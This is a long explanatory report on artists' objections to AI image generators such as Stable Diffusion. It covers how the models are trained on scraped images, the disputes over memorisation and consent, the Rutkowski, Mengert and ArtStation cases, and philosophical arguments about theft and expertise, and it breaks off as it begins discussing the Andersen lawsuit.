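# Artists' objections to AI image generators, and whether they depend on knowing how the models work

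## How image models came to be trained on artists' work, and how artists reacted

An AI image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The generators that became popular in 2022, among them Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Their developers trained them on enormous collections of captioned images, many of them gathered from the web. The collections included drawings, paintings and photographs by people who had not agreed to this use and were not paid for it. Many artists have objected, and a common reply is that they misunderstand the technology, because a generator does not paste together pieces of stored pictures. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how generators are made and what the artists said.

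Stable Diffusion is the easiest generator to examine because its makers disclosed so much about it. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach, a researcher at LMU Munich, led the work, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI, a British company, supplied computing power and released the model publicly on 22 August 2022. A week later, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." Anyone with a good graphics card could run the model at home. People could also examine the data behind it, though this took patience.

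### From captioned images to a finished model

Developers first collect training data, the images and captions they use to adjust a model's internal numbers. For Stable Diffusion, these came from LAION-5B, a collection assembled by the German nonprofit LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built it. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the short description a page attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. They then downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, to score how well each image matched its text. They discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English captions.

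This procedure did not involve asking the maker of an image for permission. Schuhmann and colleagues did "strongly recommend" using the collection in its current form only for academic research. The same paper reports that Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released for both commercial and non-commercial use, drew on several subsets of the collection.

An image contains a great many numbers, and training a model on all of them takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed running the whole process on a compressed version. An encoder shrinks each image to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder can turn a latent back into an image with some loss of detail. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, based on the dimensions in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion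 v1-1 Model Card*, the technical description by Rombach and Esser.

The training program then spoils the latent with noise. Let *z* be the latent, ε a grid of random numbers of the same size, and *t* the degree of damage. The program forms the mixture

*z*ₜ = *a*ₜ*z* + *b*ₜε

where *a*ₜ falls and *b*ₜ rises as *t* grows. A low *t* gives a slightly grainy image and a high *t* gives something close to pure static. A neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, receives *z*ₜ, *t* and a numerical version *c* of the caption. It outputs an estimate of the noise, written ε_θ(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*). The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the noise that went in and the estimate that came out:

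‖ε − ε_θ(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

The θ in this formula stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers. They start random. After each batch of images, the program shifts them all slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. CompVis lists about 1.17 million of these steps for version 1.4, released in August 2022. With 2,048 images per batch, that comes to roughly 2.4 billion images, counting repeats. When training stops, the developers save the weights, which are the finished model.

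To make a new picture, the program runs the procedure in reverse. It generates a latent of pure random noise, and the network estimates what part of it is noise, given the prompt. The program removes some of that noise and repeats the process, perhaps fifty times, before the decoder turns the result into an image. To strengthen the prompt's effect, the program commonly runs the network both with and without the prompt at each step, then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. An artist's name in the prompt steers each step towards the visual features that the training captions tied to that name. The program does not look up any training images during this process.

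### Where copying might occur

Whether a generator "copies" is a separate question for the dataset, the weights and the outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) likewise analyzes possible infringement in data collection, training and outputs under separate headings.

*Questions, answered*, a page on LAION's website, explains that LAION downloaded the pictures, computed its similarity scores and then discarded the pictures. It publishes only a list of web addresses, captions, image sizes and scores, so anyone who wants to train a model on its LAION-5B dataset must download the pictures again. The pictures were therefore copied at least twice, once by LAION and once by the developer, and the dispute is over whether that copying was lawful or fair. The word "dataset" has also caused confusion. In *Suggestion*, on the model-sharing site Hugging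 Face, the user adamhrv complained that a permissive licence on "the dataset" covered only the list of links, while readers took it to cover the images. *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights* reports that a German court dismissed a copyright claim over LAION's part in the copying.

The sharpest technical dispute is over what a model's weights contain. According to the collage claim, a model stores its training images and combines them to make new ones. But if a four-gigabyte file had to hold 2.3 billion pictures, each would get less than two bytes, about enough for one or two letters of text. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that "the model itself does not store training data". Getty Images, the picture agency suing Stability AI, did not argue otherwise. She added that the training data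 nonetheless indirectly control much of what the model does.

Two bytes per picture is an average, so the weights can hold more about some pictures than others. In memorisation, the weights encode a particular training image, so the model could in principle produce a close copy of it. This can happen when the same picture appears hundreds of times in training, because weights that reproduce it help keep the error in the formula above low. CompVis acknowledged "some degree of memorization for images that are duplicated in the training data", and noted that nobody had taken additional measures to remove duplicates. This report later covers experiments on how often memorisation happens. The Copyright Office has taken the view that weights may themselves infringe copyright, according to *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

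Artists did not invent the idea that an image model contains pictures. Stability AI's own announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described "a single file that compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes." A lay reader could understandably conclude that the file contained the pictures.

The third place is the model's outputs. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), another law firm's account, reports that the technical experts in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images distinct from its training examples, and also images that derive from a training image in part or in whole, potentially through memorisation. Getting a model to output a close copy of a memorised image is called extraction. In style imitation, the output resembles an artist's manner without copying any particular work. Most of the artists who became well known in this dispute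 in 2022 complained of style imitation or of the use of their pictures as training data, neither of which requires the model to store any pictures.

### Finding one's own work in the data

LAION-5B was public, but its billions of records were in formats that few artists could open. In late August 2022 Willison and the technology writer Andy Baio put a searchable sample of 12,096,835 records online, as Willison describes in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*. In September the Berlin artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst launched Have I Been Trained, a site where people could search all of LAION-5B by keyword or by uploading a picture. A reporter who tried it with one of his own published photographs got a result of "97% similarity", according to PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022).

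A match like that is good evidence that LAION's list contained a link to the picture, but weaker evidence that any one generator trained on it, because Stable Diffusion used subsets of LAION-5B and OpenAI kept its own training data private. Still, the search tools changed the dispute, because an artist who had only suspected that a developer used her work could now see it on a screen. Spawning, the organisation behind Have I Been Trained, objected less to "artists having fun" with other people's styles than to the use of their work on an industrial scale, according to a statement quoted in The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*.

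Artists found it harder to get their work removed from the training data than to find it there. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband Steve Henderson's painting business, asked Stability AI to remove his work and told MIT Technology Review that the company had "neither acknowledged nor answered" her email. Stability AI's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, advised artists to contact LAION. LAION now answers such requests by saying that its datasets contain only links and captions, so there are no images to remove, and that European law permits the collection for research in any case. It does offer a takedown form for personal data, such as a picture of the person who complains. In 2024 LAION replaced the original collection with Re-LAION-5B, but it did so to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material (LAION, 2024).

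### Rutkowski and Mengert

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints dragons, wizards and castles in a classical style for games such as Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. By mid-September 2022 his name had appeared in about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts on Lexica, a site that indexes them, while Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo had each appeared in about 2,000 or fewer. These figures come from the MIT Technology Review feature *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). His name was popular partly because an earlier generator had offered it as an example prompt, and partly because he had added English alt-text to his pictures online, which made them easy to scrape and linked them to relevant words. The quantity of data seems to matter less, since only 15 captions in a sample of 12 million training records mentioned him, though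 that sample was a small part of the training data.

When Rutkowski searched for his own work, he found images that carried his name but were not his, and he expected his real pictures to be lost among them within a year. He did not blame people for typing his name into prompts, which he called "a cool experiment", but said that for him and other artists "it's starting to look like a threat to our careers." He later said his name had been used in more than 400,000 prompts, according to PC Gamer. Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney* notes that he joined the class action that artists began in 2023 against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt.

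The Rutkowski prompts used a general model whose makers had not singled him out, but Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, had a model trained specifically on her work. In August 2022 Google researchers had announced DreamBooth, a method for training an existing model a little further on as few as three to five pictures of a new subject or style. Eleven days later an outside engineer published a version for Stable Diffusion. Baio (2022), in *Invasive Diffusion*, tried it on 30 photographs of himself and had a working model in about 20 minutes for 40 cents. In late October a Reddit user did the same with 32 of Mengert's illustrations, which took two and a half hours of computing and cost under $2. He released the model under an open licence, with her name as the phrase that triggered the style.

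Baio interviewed both of them. Mengert told him "it felt invasive that my name was on this tool", and that she would have refused if anyone had asked her. She could not have consented for all the pictures, since clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of them. She also thought the imitation was poor. The tool reproduced brush textures and some colours, which she called the most surface-level part of art, but missed the expressions and characters people hire her for. That made the use of her name worse, because it was attached to work she did not recognise as her own.

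The Reddit user was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student living in Canada, who hoped to make comic books with the help of AI. His defence, published on 1 November 2022, is an early and clear example of a reply that is central to this subject. He argued that training was probably fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and that nobody can copyright a style. He also argued that the original images were not in the model, since more than 100 terabytes of pictures had gone into making a four-gigabyte file. He thought many of the objections came from a misunderstanding of how the model worked, which he said was closer to "trying to recall a vivid memory from your past" than to making a collage.

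Kalu was largely right about the mechanism. But Mengert's objections, in the words Baio quotes, were about permission, ownership, her name and the quality of the result. She had not claimed that the model stored her pictures or pasted them together, so a correct explanation of diffusion would not have answered her. Kalu partly conceded this. Asked whether an artist should have any say, he paused and said the case was different because "it directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them." After hearing how Mengert felt, he took her name off the model and added a note that she had no connection with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

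In a long comment under Baio's article, one reader accepted that a model keeps parameters and no images, but said this did not matter because nobody could have built the tool without the artists' work. Another reader answered that a human artist who paints something inspired by a picture also relies on other people's work. The argument had moved from whether models store images to whether learning by machines and learning by people deserve the same treatment. Knowing how diffusion works may or may not help answer that question.

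### The ArtStation protest

ArtStation is a portfolio site where illustrators and game artists show their work to employers. In the summer of 2022, users of Stable Diffusion found that adding "trending on ArtStation" to a prompt gave almost any picture a polished digital look, because the training data included images from the site. On 5 December, the Bulgarian artist Alexander Nanitchkov wrote on Twitter that AI art rested on work "soullessly stolen and used by selfish people for profit", and posted a crossed-out "AI" logo. Four days later, the character artist Dan Eder, who said he enjoyed playing with Midjourney, objected to seeing AI images on ArtStation's front page beside work that took hundreds of hours. Edwards reported in *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation* that by 14 December the protest images dominated the site's trending page, and a search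 for "No AI Art" returned 2,099 results, each from a separate account.

ArtStation declined to ban AI images, saying it did not want to "become a gatekeeper" whose terms stifle AI research and commercialisation, according to Mezha.Media. By 16 December it had added a "NoAI" tag that let artists refuse the use of their work in AI systems. This did not satisfy the protesters, because the site treated untagged work as available and artists had to tag their pictures one at a time, USA Art News reports. That week, Stability AI and Spawning also offered to keep artists' work out of training for Stable Diffusion 3.0 if they registered on Have I Been Trained. Both schemes were opt-out, meaning that developers could use work for training unless the artist objected, and many artists thought developers should have to get permission first.

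Technical knowledge did matter to one part of the protest. Some participants hoped that flooding ArtStation with logos would disrupt Stable Diffusion, and joke posts on Twitter with garbled pictures led some people to believe this was already happening. The logos could not have affected the models then in use, because the developers had finished training them and new uploads to a website do not alter saved weights. At most, the logos might have been included in a later dataset. The protesters who believed otherwise were mistaken about their tactic, but that has no bearing on whether anyone should have asked them before using their work.

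Edwards notes that Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 processed text in a new way, and the phrase "trending on ArtStation" stopped working as a prompt, although the ArtStation pictures were probably still in the training data. The change gave artists some reason for relief if they worried only about imitation on demand, but none if they objected to the taking of the pictures. To see this, the second group would need to know that a prompt can stop working even when the pictures stay in the training data.

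### The question

Complaints about image generators often mix grievances with technical accusations. A grievance is a claim to have been wronged, for instance by having one's work used without permission. A technical accusation is a claim about what happens inside the model, and it can be true or false whatever the merits of the grievance. *Colonizing Art*, a June 2023 article by the journalist Dhar, contains both. It reports the grievance of Glendon Mellow, a Canadian nature artist whose work was in the dataset, who said that artists' works had "been treated like a strip mine". Dhar also makes a technical accusation, writing that Baio and Willison found 12 million copyrighted images in the system and that Stable Diffusion was putting out altered versions of such images. Both claims are wrong. Baio and Willison had made a sample of 12 million images searchable, and the model does not work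 by altering stored pictures.

People who noticed errors of this kind drew different conclusions from them. Kalu took them as a reason to discount many of the objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that is generally sceptical of copyright claims against AI art, was more sympathetic to the Writers Guild of America West, a screenwriters' union that had said AI makes a mosaic from its training data. EFF thought this description "a little off", but found that the union's proposal to stop studios from replacing writers "does grasp the central concern at issue very well." If EFF is right, people can misunderstand the model and still be right that someone has been wronged, or at least about what should be done in response. But this may not hold for every complaint, since the facts about a model can refute an artist's claim that it contains her painting,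 or that a certain tool will keep her style out of it. Which of the artists' complaints, then, depend on a correct account of how image generators work?

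## The case that a grievance needs no technical understanding

People who side with the artists often think that most of the complaints, like Hollie Mengert's, would survive a correct explanation of diffusion. Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone can wrong an artist by using her work even if she does not know how they used it.
2. If it is wrong to train an image generator on her work without permission, that is because a developer took the work, did not ask, earns money from the result and sells something that competes with her. She can learn all of this without knowing what happens inside the model.
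3. So her ignorance of the mechanism does not defeat her grievance.

The first premise is hard to deny. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022), an early academic statement of the artists' complaints, compares the artists' situation with that of Henrietta Lacks. Doctors took cells from Lacks, who died of cervical cancer, without her consent or her family's knowledge, and researchers later used the cells to develop the polio vaccine. Her family could have a complaint without understanding why the cells kept dividing. The comparison supports little beyond the first premise, because people disagree about whether copying a picture from a public web page is anything like taking tissue from someone's body.

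Most of the second premise is also easy to check. For example, Ghosh and Fossas list what companies charged in 2022: $15 for 115 DALL-E credits, $30 a month for unrestricted use of Midjourney, and £10 for 1,000 images from DreamStudio, the paid interface to Stable Diffusion. The difficult part is the "if", because whether those four facts add up to a wrong is a moral question, which checking the prices does not answer. The conclusion is therefore only that one particular reply to the artists fails, which leaves open whether they are right.

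### Sorting the complaints

Besides a grievance and a technical accusation, a complaint often includes a requested remedy, such as payment, disclosure, removal, a ban or a protective tool. An error in the accusation need not weaken the grievance, even when both appear in the same paragraph. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Creative Industries* (2025) describes image generators as scraping artworks and "manipulating multiple art pieces to create a new one", then reports that Greg Rutkowski is upset because people use his art without his consent. The description is wrong because a generator does not handle any artworks while it makes a picture, but removing it would leave Rutkowski's grievance just as strong. The same is true of the artist quoted in the title of a study of queer artists, *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026). A blender is a poor model of diffusion,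 but the artist was refusing permission, and a developer could respect that refusal without correcting the metaphor.

Some remedies depend more than others on how the models work. Ghosh and Fossas ask the makers of datasets to get consent before adding art, which requires no view about what a model's weights contain. They also ask developers for tools that make a trained model "unlearn" a picture if its owner withdraws consent. That request may be hard to meet, because training spreads each picture's influence across weights that billions of other pictures also shaped. Deleting the picture from the dataset after training does not change the weights.

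The table sorts the main complaints by the fact each one needs.

| Complaint | Fact it needs | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | A developer used the work, and nobody entitled to agree had agreed | Training data and the artist's contracts |
| No pay | A developer used the work and paid nothing for it | Training data and the artist's accounts |
| Lost work | Clients who would have hired her used a generator instead | The market for illustration |
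| Style imitation | Outputs resemble her manner | Outputs, side by side with her pictures |
| Stored copies | The weights encode particular pictures of hers | Experiments on the model |
| Every output is derivative | Each output reuses protected parts of the training images | Experiments on the model, and copyright law |

Only the objections in the last two rows require anyone to look inside the model, and they are not the most common. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, found that the grievances in most creative workers' lawsuits against AI companies are essentially about consent, credit and compensation. Monica Boţa-Moisin coined that trio in 2017, before the popular image generators existed, in connection with the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. Kyi and colleagues add that creative workers chiefly want to protect their careers,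 but copyright is the legal ground available to them. A copyright claim has to allege copying somewhere, which may explain why some of them make technical accusations that they do not much care about.

People can also make the simpler complaints while admitting they are unsure of the facts. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, quote an artist who thought that anyone using another person's work should make "a financial contribution", and added, "I'm still learning about this." The artist's view applies only if a generator uses other people's work, so the artist can consistently hold it without knowing whether one does.

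The complaint about lost work, unlike the others, does not require the artist's pictures to be in the training data. She could lose the same commission to a generator trained entirely on licensed photographs. Anyone can see style imitation by comparing the pictures, but not whether the model learned the style from her, since it may have learned partly from her imitators. The generators are derivative in the sense that nobody could have built them without a great many existing pictures, which is clear without any experiment. It does not follow that each output is a derivative work in the copyright sense, meaning an adaptation that reuses protected material from an earlier work.

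### An illustrator finds her pictures

Suppose a children's book illustrator searches for her name on Have I Been Trained and finds forty of her pictures. She can now say that LAION's list contains links to them. She can also say that nobody asked her permission, which she is in a better position to know than any engineer. She should still check her contracts, because a publisher may own some of the pictures, or she may have accepted a website's terms that allowed this kind of use.

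She cannot yet say that a particular company trained on her fox pictures, since Stable Diffusion used only parts of LAION's list, and she has no list to check for DALL-E 2 or Midjourney. She also cannot say that any model contains one of her pictures. To show that, she would need to get the model to produce a close copy, and even if she tried and failed, the model might still contain the picture. If a client stops calling, she cannot learn why from the search result.

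Even so, she can know that a developer owes her something without knowing how much, and the amount might surprise her. Imagine that a developer put $100 million into a fund and divided it equally among the 2.32 billion English-captioned images in LAION-5B. She would get about four cents per image, or $1.72 for her forty fox pictures. If she thinks she deserves more, she has to explain why some pictures should count for more than others. She might point to how often people type her name into prompts, which a company could count, or to how much her pictures improved the model, which is a difficult technical question.

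### Theft of labour

"Theft" is probably the most common word in the artists' protests, but it is awkward because the artists still have their pictures. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, tries to work out what they mean by it. An art heist is plainly the wrong model. Plagiarism fits some cases. A generator can reproduce a training image that a user then passes off as new, but Goetze thinks this is too uncommon to be the main complaint. A student who submits a generated picture as her own deceives her teacher, but wouldn't if she disclosed what she did. Imitating a living artist's style can take clients from that artist, but beginners also imitate artists they admire, and most people see nothing wrong with that.

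Goetze concludes that the protesters are mainly complaining about the theft of labour, and quotes a digital artist who compared training data to wheat. In the story, people build robots that harvest a farmer's wheat without consent and deliver it to bakers. The bakers think all bread is the same and cannot see why the farmer is angry. Goetze bases an argument for the artists on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and that they come to own what they make by mixing their labour with materials they have a right to use. Goetze reasons that an artist works with materials that belong to everyone, such as stories, techniques and ideas, so she owns the picture she makes from them. A developer who builds a model from her picture without permission has no more right to do so than a baker has to make a cake with stolen grain.

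Goetze makes this argument without mentioning weights or noise. Goetze does describe a generator as a captioning model run in reverse, which is inaccurate because developers train the network from the start to remove noise, but correcting the description would not affect the argument. Goetze also sets the collage claim aside in a note, remarking that it would condemn paper collages too.

The argument has other weak points. The artist loses nothing as tangible as a farmer's stolen grain. Goetze replies that theft is wrong because the owner did not consent to the use, whether or not the owner loses anything. But this stretches the word "theft" to cover a critic who quotes two lines of a poem without asking, and few people would call her a thief. Goetze therefore needs a way to tell which uses require consent, and Locke does not supply one.

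Some critics of the AI companies reject the property claim. Clarissou, in an essay on the website Red Sails, calls the artists' reaction "short-sighted at best" and objects to the idea that they have an unalienable right to their output as private property. But he thinks it is legitimate to criticise how the technology fits into systems of exploitation. This grievance does not rely on Locke's account of property and, like the Lockean one, does not depend on how the models work.

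*AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (Jiang, Brown and colleagues, 2023) lists several separate harms: economic loss, damage to reputation, plagiarism and copyright infringement. Artists can observe the first two at least in part. Goetze describes the case of Sarah Andersen, a webcomic artist. Trolls had edited her comics to carry racist messages, and she had to explain to angry readers that she had not written them. Soon afterwards she learned that image generators could mimic aspects of her style. The results were crude, but she did not have to understand diffusion to see what the same trolls might do with a better version. Plagiarism and infringement are harder to judge, because someone has to compare a particular output with a particular picture and, if the claim is that the model itself infringes, find out what the model contains.

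### What sheep farmers and patients knew

Sociologists have studied several disputes in which people without scientific training challenged experts. The best known involved sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes interviews with them. Government scientists first said there would be no effects. Six weeks later the government announced a three-week ban on sheep sales in the area, then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as alkaline clay does, but the Cumbrian hills have acid peat, from which plants take it up again. Farmers who had followed official advice to hold on to their lambs lost money.

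The farmers knew things that the scientists did not. When the scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination, the farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hillsides would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

Many farmers also suspected that much of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site next door, which had had a serious fire in 1957 and had been secretive about it. The scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, since it was about two to one in the new fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had measured came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957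 fire. The farmers were thus partly right, though they had reasoned largely from how the authorities had treated them in the past. They also held contradictory views, such as that the scientists had known the truth all along and that they were too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. None of this affected the farmers' grievance that officials had given them bad advice with great confidence and had not admitted it.

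According to *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge*, researchers have suggested in case after case that local people's knowledge was more sensitive to local conditions than the experts' accounts. The farmers were right about sheep because they had spent their lives with them. Artists have the same kind of knowledge about pictures and the business of selling them, which doesn't mean they understand image generators in some way that engineers do not. Mengert drew on this knowledge when she judged the imitation of her work to be superficial, but it would not help her work out whether the weights contain one of her drawings.

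Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, draw this line more generally. They call "lay expertise" an oxymoron. In their view, the farmers were experts without certificates, and few such people exist on any given subject. They distinguish "contributory expertise", which is enough to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold a useful conversation with those who do. They also separate both from stakeholders' rights, which require no expertise. On this view, an illustrator who knows nothing about machine learning is entitled to a say in whether developers should need her consent, because the decision affects her, but she has no special authority on what the weights contain. Collins and Evans also treat scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens, so an engineer who understands diffusion perfectly has no special authority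 on what developers owe to artists.

The AIDS activists Epstein studied in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) faced both kinds of question. They became credible participants in American medical research and changed how researchers ran clinical trials. One of them, Delaney, had earlier joined a drug trial that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. Doctors halted the trial because of the side effects, though he thought he had got a fair deal. He wanted patients to judge which risks were worth running, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*. A patient can make that judgment about his own life without studying virology. But Collins and Evans point out that the activists had to learn the language of science to represent patients within the trials process. Artists will probably have to do the same if they want to help decide how developers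 filter training data or test for memorisation.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker offers another way to describe what happens when people dismiss a complaint like this. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* she distinguishes two kinds, which Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein summarise. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes listeners give a speaker too little credibility. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society's shared concepts don't fit the experience of its marginalised members. Fricker's standard example is sexual harassment before it had a name, when women who had suffered it struggled to explain what was wrong.

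An illustrator who calls an image generator a collage machine gives listeners good reason to trust her less about generators, but not about whether anyone asked her permission. A listener who also dismisses her claim about permission because he thinks artists are hysterical about technology commits what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. If he dismisses it only through careless reasoning, he is still mistaken, but probably not in the way Fricker had in mind.

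Whether the second kind applies is more speculative. Until 2022 few artists needed a word for seeing a company turn their work into a tool that imitates it, so they borrowed words such as "theft", "plagiarism" and "collage", all of which fit badly. This may help explain why some artists describe the models wrongly, but it doesn't make their descriptions true. Artists also soon had the phrase "consent, credit and compensation", which describes most of their complaints accurately.

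### Secrecy, and critics from inside the industry

Defenders of the artists also point out that companies withheld many of the relevant facts. Kyi and colleagues note that OpenAI has insisted its training data are publicly available, but without a list, an artist cannot tell from this whether her pictures are included. A picture can also be available to look at without being free to use. Goetze adds that until recently most artists did not know anyone was collecting their work for training.

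The Cumbrian farmers had a similar experience when they asked the agriculture ministry for measurements of caesium on the hilltops from before Chernobyl. The ministry first sent them figures from after the accident, then older figures from the coast. Wynne reports that the farmers concluded the officials were either hiding the measurements or had never taken any. They could not tell which, but it would have been odd to blame them for not knowing.

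This defence works better for some kinds of ignorance than for others. Companies were secretive mainly about training data, whereas Stable Diffusion's method and weights were public. An artist who wrongly believes that Midjourney trained on a certain painting can fairly blame Midjourney for not disclosing its training data. There is less excuse for believing that Stable Diffusion pastes stored pictures together, although few illustrators read machine-learning papers, and Stability AI itself spoke of compressing the world's images into a file. Jiang and colleagues recommend rules that would force companies to disclose their training data. Such rules would let artists check the claims about consent and pay, but would not settle what the weights contain.

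Some people who build AI generators share the artists' objection, which suggests that it does not simply come from misunderstanding the technology. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had founded the AI music company Jukedeck, led the audio team at Stability AI until November 2023, when he resigned because he disagreed with the company's position that training on copyrighted work is fair use. He objected that companies were using creators' work without permission to train models whose output can compete with it, which is very close to what illustrators with no technical background had been saying for a year. He then founded Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies models whose developers had permission for their training data. *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* also has a prominent computer scientist, Timnit Gebru, as a co-author.

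Newton-Rex's resignation shows that someone can understand generative models thoroughly and still object to how companies train them, though it does not show that he is right. Many people at Stability AI understood the technology just as well and stayed, so the disagreement is probably about something other than how the models work.

### If models learn as students do

The most serious objection to this case concerns human learning. Art students study other people's pictures, copy them for practice, and later sell work that shows the influence. They do not ask every artist for permission, and are not expected to. If a model also learns from pictures and then makes new ones, perhaps its developer did not need permission either. In that case the illustrator would be wrong to think that someone should have asked her, even though nobody did. As Goetze frames the dilemma, either most art is theft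 or AI art is not theft either.

This threatens the second premise of the original argument, that the facts that matter are visible from outside. Whether a model learns like a student depends partly on what happens inside it, so the consent complaint would indirectly rest on how the model works.

One response is that machine learning and human learning are different. This may well be true, since a person does not learn to paint by estimating the noise added to billions of images. But anyone who relies on this response has to know how the models work and explain why the difference matters morally. Goetze mentions arguments of this type, such as the claim that AI cannot be creative because it has no body, but deliberately leaves them aside.

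Other critics accept the comparison with human learning for the sake of argument. An article on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes how a concept artist builds up a visual library from references and experience, then remixes it to design a frog monster. The article grants that "AI does something similar", but objects that the AI's library consists of five billion images scraped without consent, that the AI produces designs in seconds, and that it competes with the artists whose styles it uses. An artist can make these objections without knowing whether the comparison is sound.

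The reply that appeals to purpose is the most useful to someone complaining about consent. Artists put pictures online partly so that other artists can learn from them. Goetze argues that they did not put them there to supply companies with training data. Similarly, people on social media share personal details with friends, and a company uses those details to target advertisements. The complaint depends on which uses people had in mind when they shared something, and artists know best what they had in mind.

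The reply from purpose is not enough without the other two. Goetze reasons that developers needed explicit consent because there was no accepted custom of using art to train models. But there was no accepted custom of copying pictures for image search when it began, and most artists seem to have tolerated that without being asked, presumably because it brought them visitors. A new use does not always require permission, and whether it benefits or harms the people whose work it draws on seems to matter.

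Purpose also matters less when the person training the model is another creator. Kalu trained his model on Mengert's illustrations because he hoped to make comics, and an art student might have studied them for the same reason. The reply may also weaken over time, because artists who post pictures now know that someone may train a model on them. But treating this as consent would be harsh, because illustrators need online portfolios to find work.

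Scale is the most obvious difference between a model and a student. A student learns from a limited number of pictures and paints slowly, while a generator learns from billions and can produce images as fast as computing power allows. But it is not clear why this makes the learning wrong. If a person may study one picture without permission, studying billions is not automatically wrong. Overfishing is wrong because it leaves fewer fish, but looking at pictures does not use them up, as Goetze acknowledges. Paid work may run short, however, so the reply from scale depends on the further claim that generators replace artists.

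Goetze's argument about substitution is that generators take opportunities from artists who are already badly off and pass the benefits to large technology companies. Competition alone cannot be the problem, since a student who takes clients from her former teacher has not wronged him. But the work then supports the student as an artist, while a generator could take the work of a large part of the profession at once. Crawford and Schultz (2024), in *The Work of Copyright Law in the Age of Generative AI*, add that copyright gives people a temporary monopoly to encourage them to create, and algorithms do not need encouragement. A developer might answer that the people who build and use the algorithms do need encouragement.

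Substitution is a strong reason to think artists have been harmed, but not specifically a reason to think developers needed their consent. As the licensed generator shows, artists could lose the same work to a model whose developers had everyone's permission. Goetze concedes that paying royalties for training would not remedy the injustice. An artist who cares most about substitution should therefore want limits on replacing people, and a licensing scheme may give her very little.

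Together, the replies make the most convincing version of the consent complaint, which is that a company took work artists had shared for one purpose and used it, on a vast scale, to make a product that competes with them. This describes Stability AI or Midjourney better than it describes a hobbyist. A reasonable person could reject this moral argument without knowing more about diffusion.

When the developer's defenders compare a model to a student, they also make a technical claim that what happens inside the model resembles learning. It is fair to ask them for evidence. If the model held copies of the illustrator's foxes, it would be less like a student, and she could rebut the comparison quickly. An artist who knows nothing about weights cannot tell whether she can use that argument, so she has to rely on arguments about purpose and competition, which take longer to make.

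## The case that criticism should be technically informed

People who want artists to get the technology right can still accept that developers wronged artists. They can agree that nobody asked the illustrator about her fox pictures, and still think she makes a mistake if she adds that a model contains them. If that claim is false, she may lose a lawsuit that depends on it, or win a remedy for something that did not happen. People who know it is false may also stop listening to everything else she says. On this view, an artist can have a grievance without understanding image generators, but she or her lawyer needs some understanding of them to get anything done about it.

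The usual example is the lawsuit that the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on 13 January 2023.

### A "21st-century collage tool"

Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Complaint* (2023) calls AI image generators "21st-century collage tools" that violate the rights of millions of artists. The lawyers alleged that Stability AI took billions of images without permission, that training stored them in Stable Diffusion "as compressed copies", and that the program assembles a picture from these copies when someone types a prompt.

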